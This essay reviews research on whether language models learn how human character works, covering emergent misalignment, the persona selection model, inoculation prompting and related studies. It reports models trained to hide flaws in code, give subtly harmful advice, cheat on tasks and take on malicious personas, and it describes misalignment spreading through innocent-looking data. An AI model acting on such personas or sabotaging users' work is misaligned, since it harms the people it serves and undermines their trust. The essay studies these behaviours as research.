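A model can do well on a behavioural task for the wrong reason, just as it can on a questionnaire. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), people and models played a game in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. Comparing how players chose their moves is much more informative than comparing total earnings. To do this, the researchers fitted mathematical descriptions of several strategies to the moves. The strategy that best described people's choices takes into account how one's own move will influence the opponent.

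For example, when the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash predict the employer's move before making its own, its average earnings per round rose from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were less accurate than a coin toss. Groups of players that changed their moves more often tended to earn more, so Gemini may have improved simply by becoming less repetitive, rather than by starting to think about its opponent.

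## Do models learn how character works, or how people talk about it?

In pretraining, a language model learns about cheats and bullies only from what people have written. Suppose that the finished model links dishonesty with cruelty, so that fine-tuning it to lie also makes it cruel. The link could have got into the text in two ways:

- Dishonest people really are crueller than others. The people around them notice, and describe what they did in diaries, complaints, news reports and court records.
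- People believe that dishonest people are cruel, whether or not it is true. The belief shapes the villains they invent, the gossip they repeat and the warnings they give their children.

Beliefs like this, about which traits go together and what they lead to, make up ordinary people's folk theory of character. A network has to predict novels and sermons as well as court records, and pretraining doesn't label any of them as true. If poisoners in novels are usually also liars and cowards, a network that links those vices will predict novels better, even if real poisoners are about as honest and brave as other people.

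Better questionnaires would not resolve this objection. A model that had learned only the folk theory could give consistent answers, act on them, and agree closely with people, because people believe the folk theory too.

The two routes can also affect each other. Someone who believes that one theft makes a person a crook may steal once and then stop bothering to keep promises, which makes the belief slightly truer. But the objection requires only that people's beliefs about character go beyond the facts.

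### Trait ratings and the meanings of words

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models, because much of what they know about which traits go together comes from people's descriptions of themselves and others. In the 1920s, Theodore Newcomb had counsellors at a boys' summer camp record specific acts every day, such as how much a boy talked at meals. The counsellors later rated the same boys from memory, and remembered them as much more consistent than the daily records showed. Acts that were supposed to express the same trait correlated at about 0.49 in the ratings, but at about 0.14 in the records.

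In the 1970s, the anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade proposed an explanation called the systematic distortion hypothesis. They argued that we forget most of what other people do, so when we rate them from memory we fill the gaps with whatever seems to belong together. "Talkative" is close in meaning to "sociable", so we remember a talkative boy as a sociable one.

To test this, they compared three sets of numbers for the same list of behaviours. The first measured how often the behaviours went together when observers recorded them on the spot. The second measured how strongly the behaviours correlated in ratings from memory. The third measured how similar in meaning the words for the behaviours were, as judged by people who had never seen the participants. In several data sets, the ratings from memory closely matched the judgments about words, and neither matched the on-the-spot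 records nearly as well.

An earlier study by Passini and Norman (1966) supports the same conclusion. They had students rate classmates whom they had sat with for less than fifteen minutes and never spoken to. The ratings formed the same five groups of traits as ratings by people who knew each other well. The students can't have learned this pattern from the classmates they were rating, so they must have already had it in mind.

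Jack Block and colleagues (1979) replied that words may be close in meaning because the behaviours they describe go together in life. If so, accurate ratings would also match the meanings of words. Daniel Romer and William Revelle (1984) found that the comparison was flawed because the observers had usually put each act into a single category. A remark recorded as critical could not also count as hostile, which lowered the correlations. When Romer and Revelle had observers score each act on every category, the immediate scores were much more like the ratings from memory.

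That is a fair criticism of the original evidence, but it doesn't fully resolve the doubts about the ratings. When an observer scores one sarcastic remark as both critical and hostile, the scores agree partly because the two words overlap in meaning, so the correlation reflects English as much as the person who made the remark. "Dishonest" and "cowardly" overlap much less, so a correlation between them would be more informative. Pairs like this are the ones that matter for whether vices go together.

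Much like Passini and Norman's students, a language model has learned strong expectations about which traits go together, and it can apply them to a person even with almost no information about that person.

### Predicting questionnaire results from text

If ratings depend heavily on the meanings of words, researchers should be able to predict some questionnaire results without asking anyone. Jan Ketil Arnulf and colleagues (2014) tried this with surveys about leadership and motivation at work. They used language algorithms to measure how similar the items were in meaning, and used those measurements to predict how people's answers would correlate. Similarity of meaning explained 60 to 86 per cent of the variation in the response patterns. So when a survey finds that employees with inspiring managers are better motivated, some of that result may come from the wording.

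The method failed on a personality test, which is somewhat reassuring. "I like parties" and "I speak up in meetings" mean different things, so if the same people agree with both, we learn something about people. But newer language models do better with personality. Andrew Cutler and David Condon (2023) measured how similarly language models treat 435 personality adjectives, then ran a factor analysis on the results as if they were human ratings. The three largest factors resembled those from human ratings, with scores of 0.89, 0.79 and 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match. Neuroticism and openness, two of the five traits in the most widely used theory of personality, appeared only weakly.

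Björn Hommel and Ruben Arslan (2025) fine-tuned a language model to predict correlations between questionnaire items from their wording. On items left out of the fine-tuning, its predictions correlated with the results from people at 0.59 for pairs of items and 0.84 for pairs of whole scales. But they had fine-tuned the model on earlier human results, so its success does not show how much a model could learn from text alone.

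These successes may arise because written language records how traits really go together, or because people fill in questionnaires partly by consulting the folk theory, which the text also contains. The studies cannot distinguish between these explanations because they compare text with people's answers, not with their behaviour. The same doubt applies to the dark core of personality, since the evidence for it comes mostly from questionnaires. If models trained to be narcissistic also give callous answers, as people's answers would lead us to expect, the match may only reflect a folk theory common to both.

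### The persona selection model

A folk theory would matter less if it affected only what a model writes about other people. In their persona selection model, Marks and colleagues explain how it could also control the model's own conduct. Their account has four steps:

1. Pretraining teaches the network a distribution over personas, based on real people, fictional characters, and real and fictional AI systems. This includes many guesses about what the Assistant might be like.
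2. Fine-tuning treats each example as evidence about the Assistant. Personas that would have given the answer in the example gain weight, and personas that would not have given it lose weight.
3. The result is still a distribution, so chance and the rest of the conversation affect which version of the Assistant answers.
4. To predict what the system will do, we should ask what the Assistant, as the network represents it, would do.

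Step 2 is Bayes' rule, with each persona as a hypothesis about the Assistant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network allows for three possible Assistants and then sees examples in which the Assistant hides a flaw in a user's code:

| Possible Assistant | Before training | Chance it would hide a flaw | After one example | After three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 90% | 1% | 20% | Less than 0.1% |
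| Careless | 9% | 30% | 60% | 25% |
| Malicious | 1% | 90% | 20% | 75% |

After three examples, the Assistant is probably malicious. But the examples contain only code, so the model must rely on pretraining to predict how a malicious programmer would treat a bored stranger. If malicious characters in the pretraining text give cruel advice 80 per cent of the time, and the other two types never do, the model will give it 60 per cent of the time. Suppose real saboteurs give cruel advice only 10 per cent of the time. With everything else the same, we should expect a real programmer who had hidden three flaws to give it only 7.5 per cent of the time. The model would have exaggerated the link eightfold, and the fine-tuning experiment would not reveal the mistake, however carefully it was done.

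Marks and colleagues explain the insecure-code result by saying that "a person who does one is more likely to do the other". This explanation only requires that to be true of people as the training text depicts them. So if the persona selection model is right, emergent misalignment is primarily evidence about written characters. It suggests that characters who would secretly sabotage someone's work tend to be nasty in other ways too, whether or not real saboteurs are.

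Two other experiments that Marks and colleagues describe show that a link can come from either kind of text. In one, researchers fine-tuned a model to use old-fashioned names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, claiming, for example, that the United States has 38 states. The country did have 38 states for part of that century, when people used those names. In the other, researchers trained a model to answer like the good Terminator from the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, it behaved like the evil Terminator from the first film, which is set in that year. Only the films connect 1984 with a murderous robot, so a network can evidently learn a link between a date and a character from fiction alone, and the link can affect how it behaves.

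Models can also learn a character's behavior from descriptions alone, without any story. In a 2023 experiment, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the sentence that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although they had given it no examples of this. This is a problem for anyone who wants to learn about people from models, because a general statement about a character can be as effective as an example for a model, whereas children go on lying even though their parents often tell them that liars come to a bad end.

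The persona selection model is incomplete. If fine-tuning followed Bayes' rule exactly, 6,000 examples of sabotage would remove nearly all doubt that the Assistant was malicious, yet GPT-4o gave bad answers only about a fifth of the time. The network may treat programming and conversation as different situations, with a somewhat different Assistant in each. Marks and colleagues allow for this, since they do not claim the Assistant is one consistent character.

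Subliminal learning is harder to explain. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a student model inheriting a teacher model's misalignment through seemingly benign training data. If the data really look innocent, an ordinary reader would see no evidence of bad character in them. Some misalignment may therefore spread through quirks of the networks, without anything that deserves to be called a persona. Such misalignment would be even less informative about people.

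Marks and colleagues also warn that their evidence from inside the network may be biased. Patterns learned in pretraining may be easier to interpret than patterns learned later, so researchers may find the ones reused from pretraining and miss the rest. The evidence is still suggestive. In one study, the Assistant's position in the network's internal activity was close to that of helpful, professional human characters, and the base model already contained the relevant dimension before assistant training.

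### Emergent alignment

If training on a narrow vice selects a bad character, training on a narrow virtue should select a good one. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, using Mistral 7B, a small open model that they had first fine-tuned to be helpful without regard to safety. They wrote four "constitutions", or sets of principles. Three came from ethical theories: consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes; deontology, which holds that some rules bind us whatever the outcome; and virtue ethics. The fourth described an assistant subordinate to humans.

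For each constitution, another model criticised and rewrote answers to harmful requests, and the researchers fine-tuned models on the results. They trained some models on 500 examples covering many kinds of harm, and others on 500 examples about only harassment or only illegal acts. They had already removed examples from these narrower sets that also belonged to certain other categories. They also trained every model on 500 ordinary helpful examples.

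Training on one kind of harm made the models safer in general, including on kinds of harm that the researchers had filtered out of the training data. This is the reverse of emergent misalignment, but it is only weak evidence for the persona selection model. A model that has learned to refuse requests for help with harassment may have learned a single habit, refusing anything that resembles a harmful request, without any change of character.

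The persona selection model more specifically predicts that a language model will take on the particular kind of goodness its training examples imply. To test this, Del Pinal and colleagues showed each model a range of ethical statements and asked, "Is the following statement something you would say?" The models tended to endorse the ethical outlook behind their training. For example, a model trained on a narrow set of consequentialist answers agreed significantly more with consequentialist beliefs than with deontological ones.

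A simple habit of refusing cannot explain that result. But the result doesn't show that models have learned how moral character works in people, and it may be evidence that they haven't. A person who refuses to help a bully because of the pain it would cause doesn't necessarily think lying is fine whenever it does more good. Few people follow one ethical theory consistently, though philosophy books often describe imaginary people who do. The rewritten answers probably also contained some of the vocabulary of the theory behind them, and a question about what one "would say" is a good way to detect a change in vocabulary.

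Some of the constitutions carried over to new cases better than others. Del Pinal and colleagues work from the idea that an outlook, however good, will carry over badly if the pretraining text does not represent it robustly. If they are right, how well a virtue carries over to new cases in a model depends partly on how much people have written about it. A person does not find generosity easier to practise because more philosophers have discussed it. Testing the idea properly would require counting how often each outlook appears in the pretraining data, which Mistral has not released.

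### Where do the bad personas come from?

Models trained on bad examples often give answers that read like a villain's lines, which Wang and colleagues call "stereotypically malicious". In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to find the kinds of text behind these answers. They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law and security, and looked for internal features that were more active in these models than in models trained on good advice. They then turned up selected features in the models trained on good advice to see which ones produced malicious answers.

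The strongest was a feature in Google's Gemma 3 that is normally active when someone tries to make a chatbot play an "evil" or "uncensored" character. Turning it up led to bad answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning on bad advice. In the smaller Gemma 2, the three strongest features produced quite different characters in response to the same question. One declared that the whole world should worship it, another laid down strict rules about the proper conduct of men and women, and the third gave speeches to rouse the masses. So even if the bad behaviour comes from written villains, those villains do not all have the same vices.

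Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that activated these features most. Many were blogs and opinion posts on politics or morals, and many were fan pages describing fictional characters. Manipulative villains and people who dominate others came up repeatedly. But the results also included first-person accounts of abuse, which presumably describe real events. The list therefore contains both talk about character and apparent records of how people behaved. This evidence is correlational, so a document that activates a feature may have had nothing to do with how the model learned it. The documents also came from a public collection that only resembles the four models' pretraining data.

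The researchers also fine-tuned models on the documents they had found. This mostly made the models incoherent, which suggests that reading about villains is not enough to make an assistant villainous. In the most successful case, Gemma 3 gave bad answers 4.6 per cent of the time and incoherent ones 32 per cent of the time. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini write new questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Training on these produced bad answers 10.4 per cent of the time, with far less incoherence. The rate was about 4 per cent when the questions and answers were inspired by randomly chosen documents, so the villainous content was responsible for a good part of the effect.

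Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning does not create a new persona but attaches an existing one to the assistant's role. A fan page about a tyrant may describe the persona well but look nothing like an assistant's answer. Their suggestion fits the persona selection model, but they could not tell whether the format or the model-written phrasing made the difference. As far as they know, every fine-tuning dataset that has produced emergent misalignment was written by a language model. If the phrasing is essential, the experiments may mostly show one model learning another model's portrayal of a bad assistant, which is two steps removed from how people actually behave.

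### Changing the text

Researchers can test what a model learns from a particular kind of writing by adding or removing that writing and training the model again. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, varying how many documents described AI systems behaving badly or well. The documents were synthetic and did not record anything real AI systems had done. Extra documents about badly behaved AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often. Extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced such choices from 45 per cent to 9 per cent. Later assistant training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

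This is the clearest demonstration that the folk-theory route works, because beliefs about a kind of character changed conduct without any true record of that character. But the documents described AI systems, and the Assistant is one, so they were directly relevant to the role the model was about to play. Nobody has shown that adding stories about accountants who are both dishonest and cruel to the training data would make a model link those vices in the Assistant, though the persona selection model implies that it might.

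Older text offers a different kind of test. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe Talkie, a language model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court judgments. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on web pages. They ask how much of what we know about language models is about human language and culture in general, and how much is about the web. The same question arises for emergent misalignment, since the web is full of stories and jokes about evil computers.

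Researchers reportedly reproduced emergent misalignment in Talkie in October 2026, but had to use examples of bad behaviour that suited the period of its training text. If the result is sound, the effect does not require modern stories about rogue chatbots. The need for period examples would also fit the persona selection model. A network trained on no text about computer security could not connect a security flaw with sabotage, so flawed code would not be evidence of a bad character. But we could not tell from the result whether Talkie had learned about vice from court judgments or from melodrama, because its training text contains both.

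Some of Talkie's characters are certainly not modeled on real people. In *Who does Talkie say it is?*, the historian Benjamin Breen asked the model "Who are you?" while turning single neurons up or down. The answers included an Egyptian who cleanses sins, a water-hen, and Rebellion personified. Breen's informal collection can't show how common such answers are, but no real person ever behaved like Rebellion, so the model must have learned to speak as an allegorical figure from texts that contain such figures.

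Talkie is imperfect evidence about the past. Levine and colleagues found that their filter had let in some later text, since the model could name laws from Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. According to Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, its makers fine-tuned the chat version on etiquette manuals, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides, then used a language model to judge its answers. The programmer Simon Willison quotes them as admitting that this feedback "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". The base model is therefore a better starting point for a psychologist studying character in the 1920s.

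### In defence of text

None of this shows that models learn only the folk theory. People write down a great deal of what they and others actually do, and a network that predicted diaries as if they were novels would predict them badly. Suppose that 80 per cent of dishonest characters in novels are cruel, but only 20 per cent of dishonest people in diaries are, and that the network sees equal numbers of each. If it always predicts a 50 per cent chance of cruelty, its average error on this point, by the measure used in pretraining, is 1 bit. If it learns to tell diaries from novels and adjusts its prediction, the error falls to about 0.72 bits. Pretraining therefore rewards a network for learning both how people behave and how authors make dishonest characters behave.

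This is the best reply to the objection, but it raises the question of which theory of character fine-tuning draws on. A single network may contain both a fairly accurate theory and a melodramatic one, and use whichever suits the document. A chat with an assistant is neither a diary nor a novel, so we can't tell in advance which it will be. In the insecure-code experiments, the sarcastic and satirical features suggest that fine-tuning drew heavily on the melodramatic theory. A fine-tuned model might therefore behave like a cartoon villain and still predict quite accurately, if asked, how a real embezzler would treat his family. Psychologists who want to learn about people might do better to ask a base model to continue realistic case histories than to corrupt an assistant.

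Factual writing can also distort, because people don't choose whom to write about at random. Suppose a tenth of the people in a town are dishonest, a tenth are cruel, and the two vices are unrelated. The local paper reports only on people with at least one of them. Every honest person in the paper is therefore cruel, but only a tenth of the dishonest people are. Even if every report is true, a network trained on the paper would learn a negative correlation between the vices that doesn't exist in the town. This is the opposite of the distortion in the novels.

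The folk theory may also be partly right. People need to tell who will cheat them, and centuries of practice have probably taught them something. Ziva Kunda and Richard Nisbett (1986) found that people were fairly good at judging how consistent abilities such as spelling are from one occasion to the next. People were also right that someone who is more honest than others on one occasion is likely to be so on another, but they greatly overestimated the consistency of social behaviour such as honesty and friendliness.

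If a model had learned a folk theory that was right about the direction of relationships between traits but wrong about their strength, it could still suggest which traits to study together. But psychologists could get the same suggestions by asking people what they believe.

### How could we tell which a model has learned?

The most useful cases are those in which people's beliefs about character are known to be wrong. For example, Kunda and Nisbett found that people overestimate how consistent character traits are across situations. In Hartshorne and May's study of schoolchildren, two tests of honesty correlated at 0.23 on average. At that correlation, if scores follow a bell-shaped curve, the more honest of two children on one test will also be the more honest on the other only about 57% of the time. Researchers could fine-tune many copies of a model to be honest to different degrees in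 one situation, then check how often the more honest of two copies is also the more honest in another situation. If it nearly always were, the models would match people's beliefs about character better than they match people's behavior.

People also expect good-looking strangers to have better characters, and writers often give villains scars and ugly faces. But when Alan Feingold reviewed the research in 1992, he found almost no relation between people's looks and their measured personality traits. Researchers could fine-tune a model on cruel answers that never mention appearance, then ask it to describe its own face. If it described an ugly one, the training would have selected a character from fiction. The test is a little indirect, since a model has to invent a face, but we would expect a stereotype to show in an invented face.

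A larger study could use many pairs of vices at once. For each pair, the researchers would measure how much training a model on one vice produces the other, how strongly people believe the two go together, and how strongly they go together in people's observed behaviour. Since beliefs are partly accurate, the model's links could match behaviour merely because they match beliefs. Suppose that the model's links correlate at 0.5 with behaviour and 0.8 with beliefs, and that beliefs correlate at 0.6 with behaviour. The correlation between the model and behaviour, once we allow for beliefs, is

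(0.5 − 0.8 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.6²)) = 0.02 / 0.48 ≈ 0.04.

An apparently respectable correlation of 0.5 would then contain almost no information about behaviour beyond what people already believe. The researchers would need to survey enough people to measure those beliefs accurately, because any beliefs the survey missed would look like knowledge of behaviour.

Talkie and its modern twin allow a comparison across time. Writers in the 1920s often treated drinking and gambling as signs of a generally bad character, but many writers today do not. If training on dishonest answers made Talkie recommend drinking and gambling while its twin recommended neither, the simplest explanation would be that each had learned its own period's beliefs. But real behaviour may also have changed. During Prohibition, an American who wanted a drink usually had to deal with criminals, so drinking and lawbreaking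 really did go together. Levine and colleagues also found that Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, partly, they suspect, because of badly scanned text. The two models might behave differently just because Talkie is weaker.

Researchers with enough computing power could control the pretraining text directly, as Tice and colleagues did. They could invent a link that nobody believes in, such as that stingy people are unusually brave, and train two models on text that contains it. One model would get the link through stories and proverbs, the other through realistic records of what particular people did. The researchers would then fine-tune both models to be stingy and test how bravely they act. If only the records had an effect, we could be more confident that models separate evidence from hearsay. If the stories and proverbs had as much effect, finding a link between two vices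 in an ordinary model would give us little reason to expect the same link in people.

The strongest evidence that a model had learned from real conduct would be a correct prediction of a link in human behaviour that people do not expect. Psychologists would have to publish the prediction before collecting the data, show that ordinary people do not expect the link, and measure behaviour without relying on ratings. They would also have to report every surprising prediction that failed.

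## Do models acquire traits in the way people do?

A language model could learn from its training text exactly how honest and dishonest people behave, and still acquire its own honesty in a way no person does. Many claims about character concern how it forms or decays, such as that small lies lead to bigger ones. An experiment on a model can support such a claim only if the model's training resembles something that happens in a person's life.

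### How people come by their traits

In Book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle compares virtue to a craft. People learn to play the lyre by playing it, and they become just by doing just things. At first a child shares sweets because a parent insists. With practice, she starts to notice for herself when sharing is right, and to enjoy it. Aristotle treats this pleasure as a test of virtue, so someone who gives money away but resents it is not yet generous. He also requires virtuous people to know what they are doing, choose it for its own sake, and act from a settled character.

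Psychologists have found that children can develop a conscience in more than one way. Grazyna Kochanska (1997) followed children from toddlerhood to about the age of five. Timid toddlers developed a stronger conscience if their mothers disciplined them gently. For fearless toddlers, gentle discipline made little difference, but a secure and warm relationship with their mother did. Gentle discipline probably makes a timid child anxious enough to take it in, while a fearless child needs another motive to cooperate, such as affection. So the effect of reward and punishment depends on the child's emotions and on the child's relationship with the person giving them.

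All this happens to one person, who remembers it and has something to lose. A boy who lies to his friends may lose them, and if he admits to breaking a window, he may have to pay for it.

### How a model comes by its traits

Fine-tuning adjusts a network in the same way as pretraining. If a training example pairs a request for code with a reply that has a security flaw, the training program calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each adjustable number would make that reply more likely. It then changes all the numbers at once by tiny amounts.

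The model does not have to produce any answers itself during this process. In the insecure-code experiment, the researchers supplied the 6,000 flawed programs, and training made the model more likely to write similar ones. It is as if a lyre teacher could adjust a pupil's brain directly until the pupil was likely to play a recorded tune. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers it produces, is more like practice, but most experiments on emergent misalignment use ready-made examples.

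Fine-tuning also starts from a network that can already write as many different characters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) concludes that assistant training moves a model towards one part of this range of characters but "only loosely tethers" it there. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own workings, often make it drift away. We would not expect a kind nurse's character to change whenever a patient started to cry.

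How far a new trait spreads in a model can depend on a technical choice that parents don't have when raising a child. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they then gave unsafe advice on others, such as home repairs. For most pairs of subjects, when the rate for one was plotted against the rate for the other, all five models fell close to a single line. Changing the speed or length of the training moved a model along the line but hardly changed the line itself.

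Training only part of the network did change how broadly the vice spread from the same lessons. The line from medicine to home repairs had a slope of 0.63 when the researchers changed only the first three layers of each network, and 0.37 when they changed only the last three. (They plotted the rates on a transformed scale, so the slopes are not simple ratios.) Flattery, however, spread to other subjects almost completely, whichever layers they trained.

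A model can pick up traits from people in stories, though it has no parents or friends to learn from. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about one person helping another. In 100 of them, the helper responded to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. After the training, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of its conversations with users who insulted it, up from 0.3 per cent before, and in none of those with polite users.

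The Assistant took on more from characters who resembled it. When helpful characters had a habit of talking about bees and dismissive characters had a habit of talking about crows, it mostly talked about bees. Children are similarly selective. David Perry and Kay Bussey (1979) found that children tend to copy adults of their own sex, particularly when those adults all make the same choice. But when the researchers instructed a model to be unhelpful, it showed more of the unhelpful characters' habits. The same training had given different habits to different personas, whereas a girl who takes after her favourite aunt does not usually also acquire unexpressed habits from an uncle she dislikes.

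A model can even acquire a dislike without anything unpleasant happening to it, whereas most people who dislike spreadsheets, for example, have had to use them. In another experiment in *Story Imprinting*, a helper gave good advice about spreadsheets while the narrator hinted, by describing the helper's body language, that the helper disliked them. After 4,000 such stories, the model Kimi-K2.6 became less likely to choose spreadsheet work over comforting someone.

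### Which differences matter for character?

The philosopher Robert Long lists five differences in *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay*. Language models did not evolve by natural selection, and they usually have no body. They exist in separate episodes, which people can pause and restart, and people can copy them and run the copies side by side. They learned language first, so any experiences they might have would have to grow out of language, while people can have experiences without words. Long does not think any of these differences rules out a human-like trait, and some have little to do with character.

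Of the differences between models and people, the fact that models can be copied seems to matter least. Having a million copies would not make a model less honest, just as having an identical twin does not make a person less honest.

Natural selection probably gave people the beginnings of sympathy and shame, which parents then build on. A model doesn't start with these, but it learns from an enormous amount of text written by people who have those feelings. Whether the text is a good substitute depends on the theory being tested. It may be enough for testing a theory about which acts people call shameful, but testing a theory that shame stops people from lying requires a model with something that plays the same role as shame.

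The lack of a body matters more for some virtues than others. Aristotle's temperance concerns the pleasures of food, drink and sex, so it doesn't apply to a model. Courage requires having something to lose, which a model may not have. Honesty depends less on the body, since a person can admit a mistake without any bodily feeling. But people often lie because they are afraid, and a model may have no equivalent of that fear.

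A model's conversations are normally separate, which affects how its traits form more than whether they last. A disposition produced by fine-tuning lasts because the changed weights stay in the network. But a model that deceives a user normally carries nothing from that conversation into the next, so it cannot miss the user's trust or find lying easier the next time. If small lies lead to larger ones in people, the explanation must involve something that stays with the liar. A researcher could look for this escalation within one long conversation or in a system with a memory, but not across separate conversations with an unchanged model.

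The most important difference between models and people may be that models learn language first. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2006) found that 18-month-old children would pick up an object that an adult had dropped and could not reach. Children of that age know few words, so they can begin helping before they learn what people call it. A language model starts with descriptions of behaviour, which is one reason a mistaken folk theory could affect its conduct so much.

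### Why does asking for bad behaviour make it spread less?

Inoculation prompting seems the most human of the findings about how models acquire traits. Researchers ask for an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model shows less of it later, when nobody asks. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) began with a harmless case, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions with answers written in Spanish, in capital letters. The model learned both habits. In another run, they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every example and removed it after training. The model then answered in English, but still often in capitals.

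Tan and colleagues next trained models on insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes in art and music, three kinds of data that make models broadly malicious. They put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example. When they tested the models without that sentence, most of the broad malice was gone, but the models still had the narrow habit they had learned, such as writing insecure code. For insecure code, a more specific instruction telling the model that its code often contained subtle errors also worked. A nearly identical instruction that didn't mention errors did not work, so the effect depends on what the instruction means.

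A second team, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), tested the method in *Inoculation Prompting* on training data that taught a useful skill together with a fault. In one of four settings, the correct answer to every mathematics problem was also the user's own guess, so a model could learn to solve the problems or simply to agree with the user. Asking for the fault during training reduced it in all four settings without much loss of the skill.

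Marks and colleagues explain the effect by comparing it with raising a child. A child praised for bullying learns to bully, but one praised for playing the bully well in a school play only learns to act. In the same way, flawed code suggests a malicious assistant only if nobody asked for the flaws.

The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed a similar theory about people in the 1960s. He argued that people often learn about their own attitudes by observing what they do, much as they learn about other people's. If something external explains the act, such as an order or a payment, they conclude less about themselves. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) tested a version of the idea on 51 nursery-school children who liked drawing. Some drew to get a certificate the researchers had promised. A week or two later, these children spent about 9 per cent of their free time drawing, compared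 with about 17 per cent for children who had drawn without any reward. The certificate had apparently given them another explanation for why they were drawing.

Edward Deci and colleagues (1999) reviewed 128 studies and found that rewards for taking part in an activity reduced people's later interest in it by about 0.4 standard deviations, though other psychologists think this drop occurs only under limited conditions. This is reasonable evidence that an outside reason for an act can weaken the act's effect on what people do later. But most of the evidence concerns pleasant activities like drawing, and an outside reason may work differently for wrongdoing.

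For example, a junior accountant whose manager tells her to falsify a report has an excuse, and may not conclude that she is dishonest. But the excuse makes falsifying the next report easier. Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand (2003) describe how organisations draw new employees into corruption this way, with small requests and ready-made justifications. If they are right, asking people to do wrong sometimes makes wrongdoing spread, which is the opposite of inoculation.

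Research on labels raises another difficulty. Richard Miller, Philip Brickman and Diana Bolen (1975) had one class of schoolchildren told repeatedly that they were tidy and another that they ought to be tidy. The first class dropped less litter. A bad label may also do harm. In Florida, judges can withhold a formal conviction from someone guilty of a felony. Ted Chiricos and colleagues (2007) compared nearly 96,000 offenders and found that those with a formal conviction were more likely to reoffend within two years, although judges may have withheld convictions from the people they expected to do well.

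If labels worked this way on models, telling GPT-4.1 thousands of times that it was malicious and evil should have made it worse. The school play is a good comparison for an instruction that requests flawed code, but a poor one for an instruction that calls the model evil, because nobody would try to make a child gentle by calling him a bully whenever he hit someone.

The difference may arise because a model's conversations are separate episodes, an item on Long's list. A child remembers what people called him, but a model's later conversations do not contain the instruction, and much of what the model learned may depend on it. This would also explain why inoculated behaviour can return when a new prompt resembles the one used in training, as Dubiński and colleagues found.

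### Less to learn

Both teams also explain the effect without mentioning character. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the training examples less surprising, which puts less pressure on the network to change. Wichers and colleagues found that the more strongly an instruction produced the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it usually worked as an inoculation.

The mathematics of fine-tuning shows why this could happen. If the network gives the correct next token a probability of *p*, the training pushes up that token's score in proportion to

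1 − *p*.

Suppose a model would normally give a flawed line of code a probability of 0.02. The push from training is then 0.98. If an instruction to write flawed code has already raised the probability to 0.9, the push is only 0.1. This reduction happens whether or not anything in the network represents the assistant's motives.

Psychologists use a similar rule for how animals learn to expect things. In the model that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, an animal learns in proportion to the difference between what happens and what it expected. Leon Kamin had found that rats which already expected a shock after a noise learned little about a light that later accompanied the noise. On this comparison, the instruction is like the noise. It already accounts for the bad behaviour, so the training changes little else. (The effect in rats may be less reliable than textbooks suggest,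 because Elisa Maes and colleagues failed to find it in 15 experiments in 2016.)

If this explanation is complete, inoculation is evidence about learning in general and hardly at all about character, since a rat can learn from surprise without having any view of its own character. But some evidence suggests that surprise is not the full explanation. Wichers and colleagues report that some instructions protected a base model from learning to cheat on programming tests even though they had not made it cheat beforehand. They suspect the instructions did not make it cheat because the base model was bad at following instructions. Whatever the reason, the instructions must have protected the model in some way other than by making cheating more likely before training.

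The self-perception account would be more convincing if bad training also changed how a model describes itself. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad data, then asked them "Who are you?" a hundred times. Most gave a wide variety of answers and often failed to name their maker. In nearly every case, the models' ability to tell their own news summaries from Claude's also fell to about chance. When GPT-4.1 first learned to recognise its own summaries, later training on unpopular tastes increased misalignment less on all four of the researchers' measures.

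They conclude that the models lose their character instead of adopting a coherent bad one. This further suggests that the assistant's identity is somehow involved, but it makes the comparison with humans harder. People don't forget who they are when they develop a taste for out-of-tune recorder solos or do something shameful, though in the second case they may think worse of themselves.

### What old bird names do to a model

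In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported a group of results they call weird generalization. In one of them, the bird-name experiment, a model answered as if the United States still had 38 states. The model also named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention, according to the paper's abstract, which *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) quotes.

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts that fitted Adolf Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner. Owain Evans, who leads the research group TruthfulAI, told Qureshi (2026) that the model then gave its name as Adolf Hitler, correctly named his mother and talked about expanding Germany, although the training data contained no politics. The researchers got similar results with facts about American presidents, including some much less famous ones.

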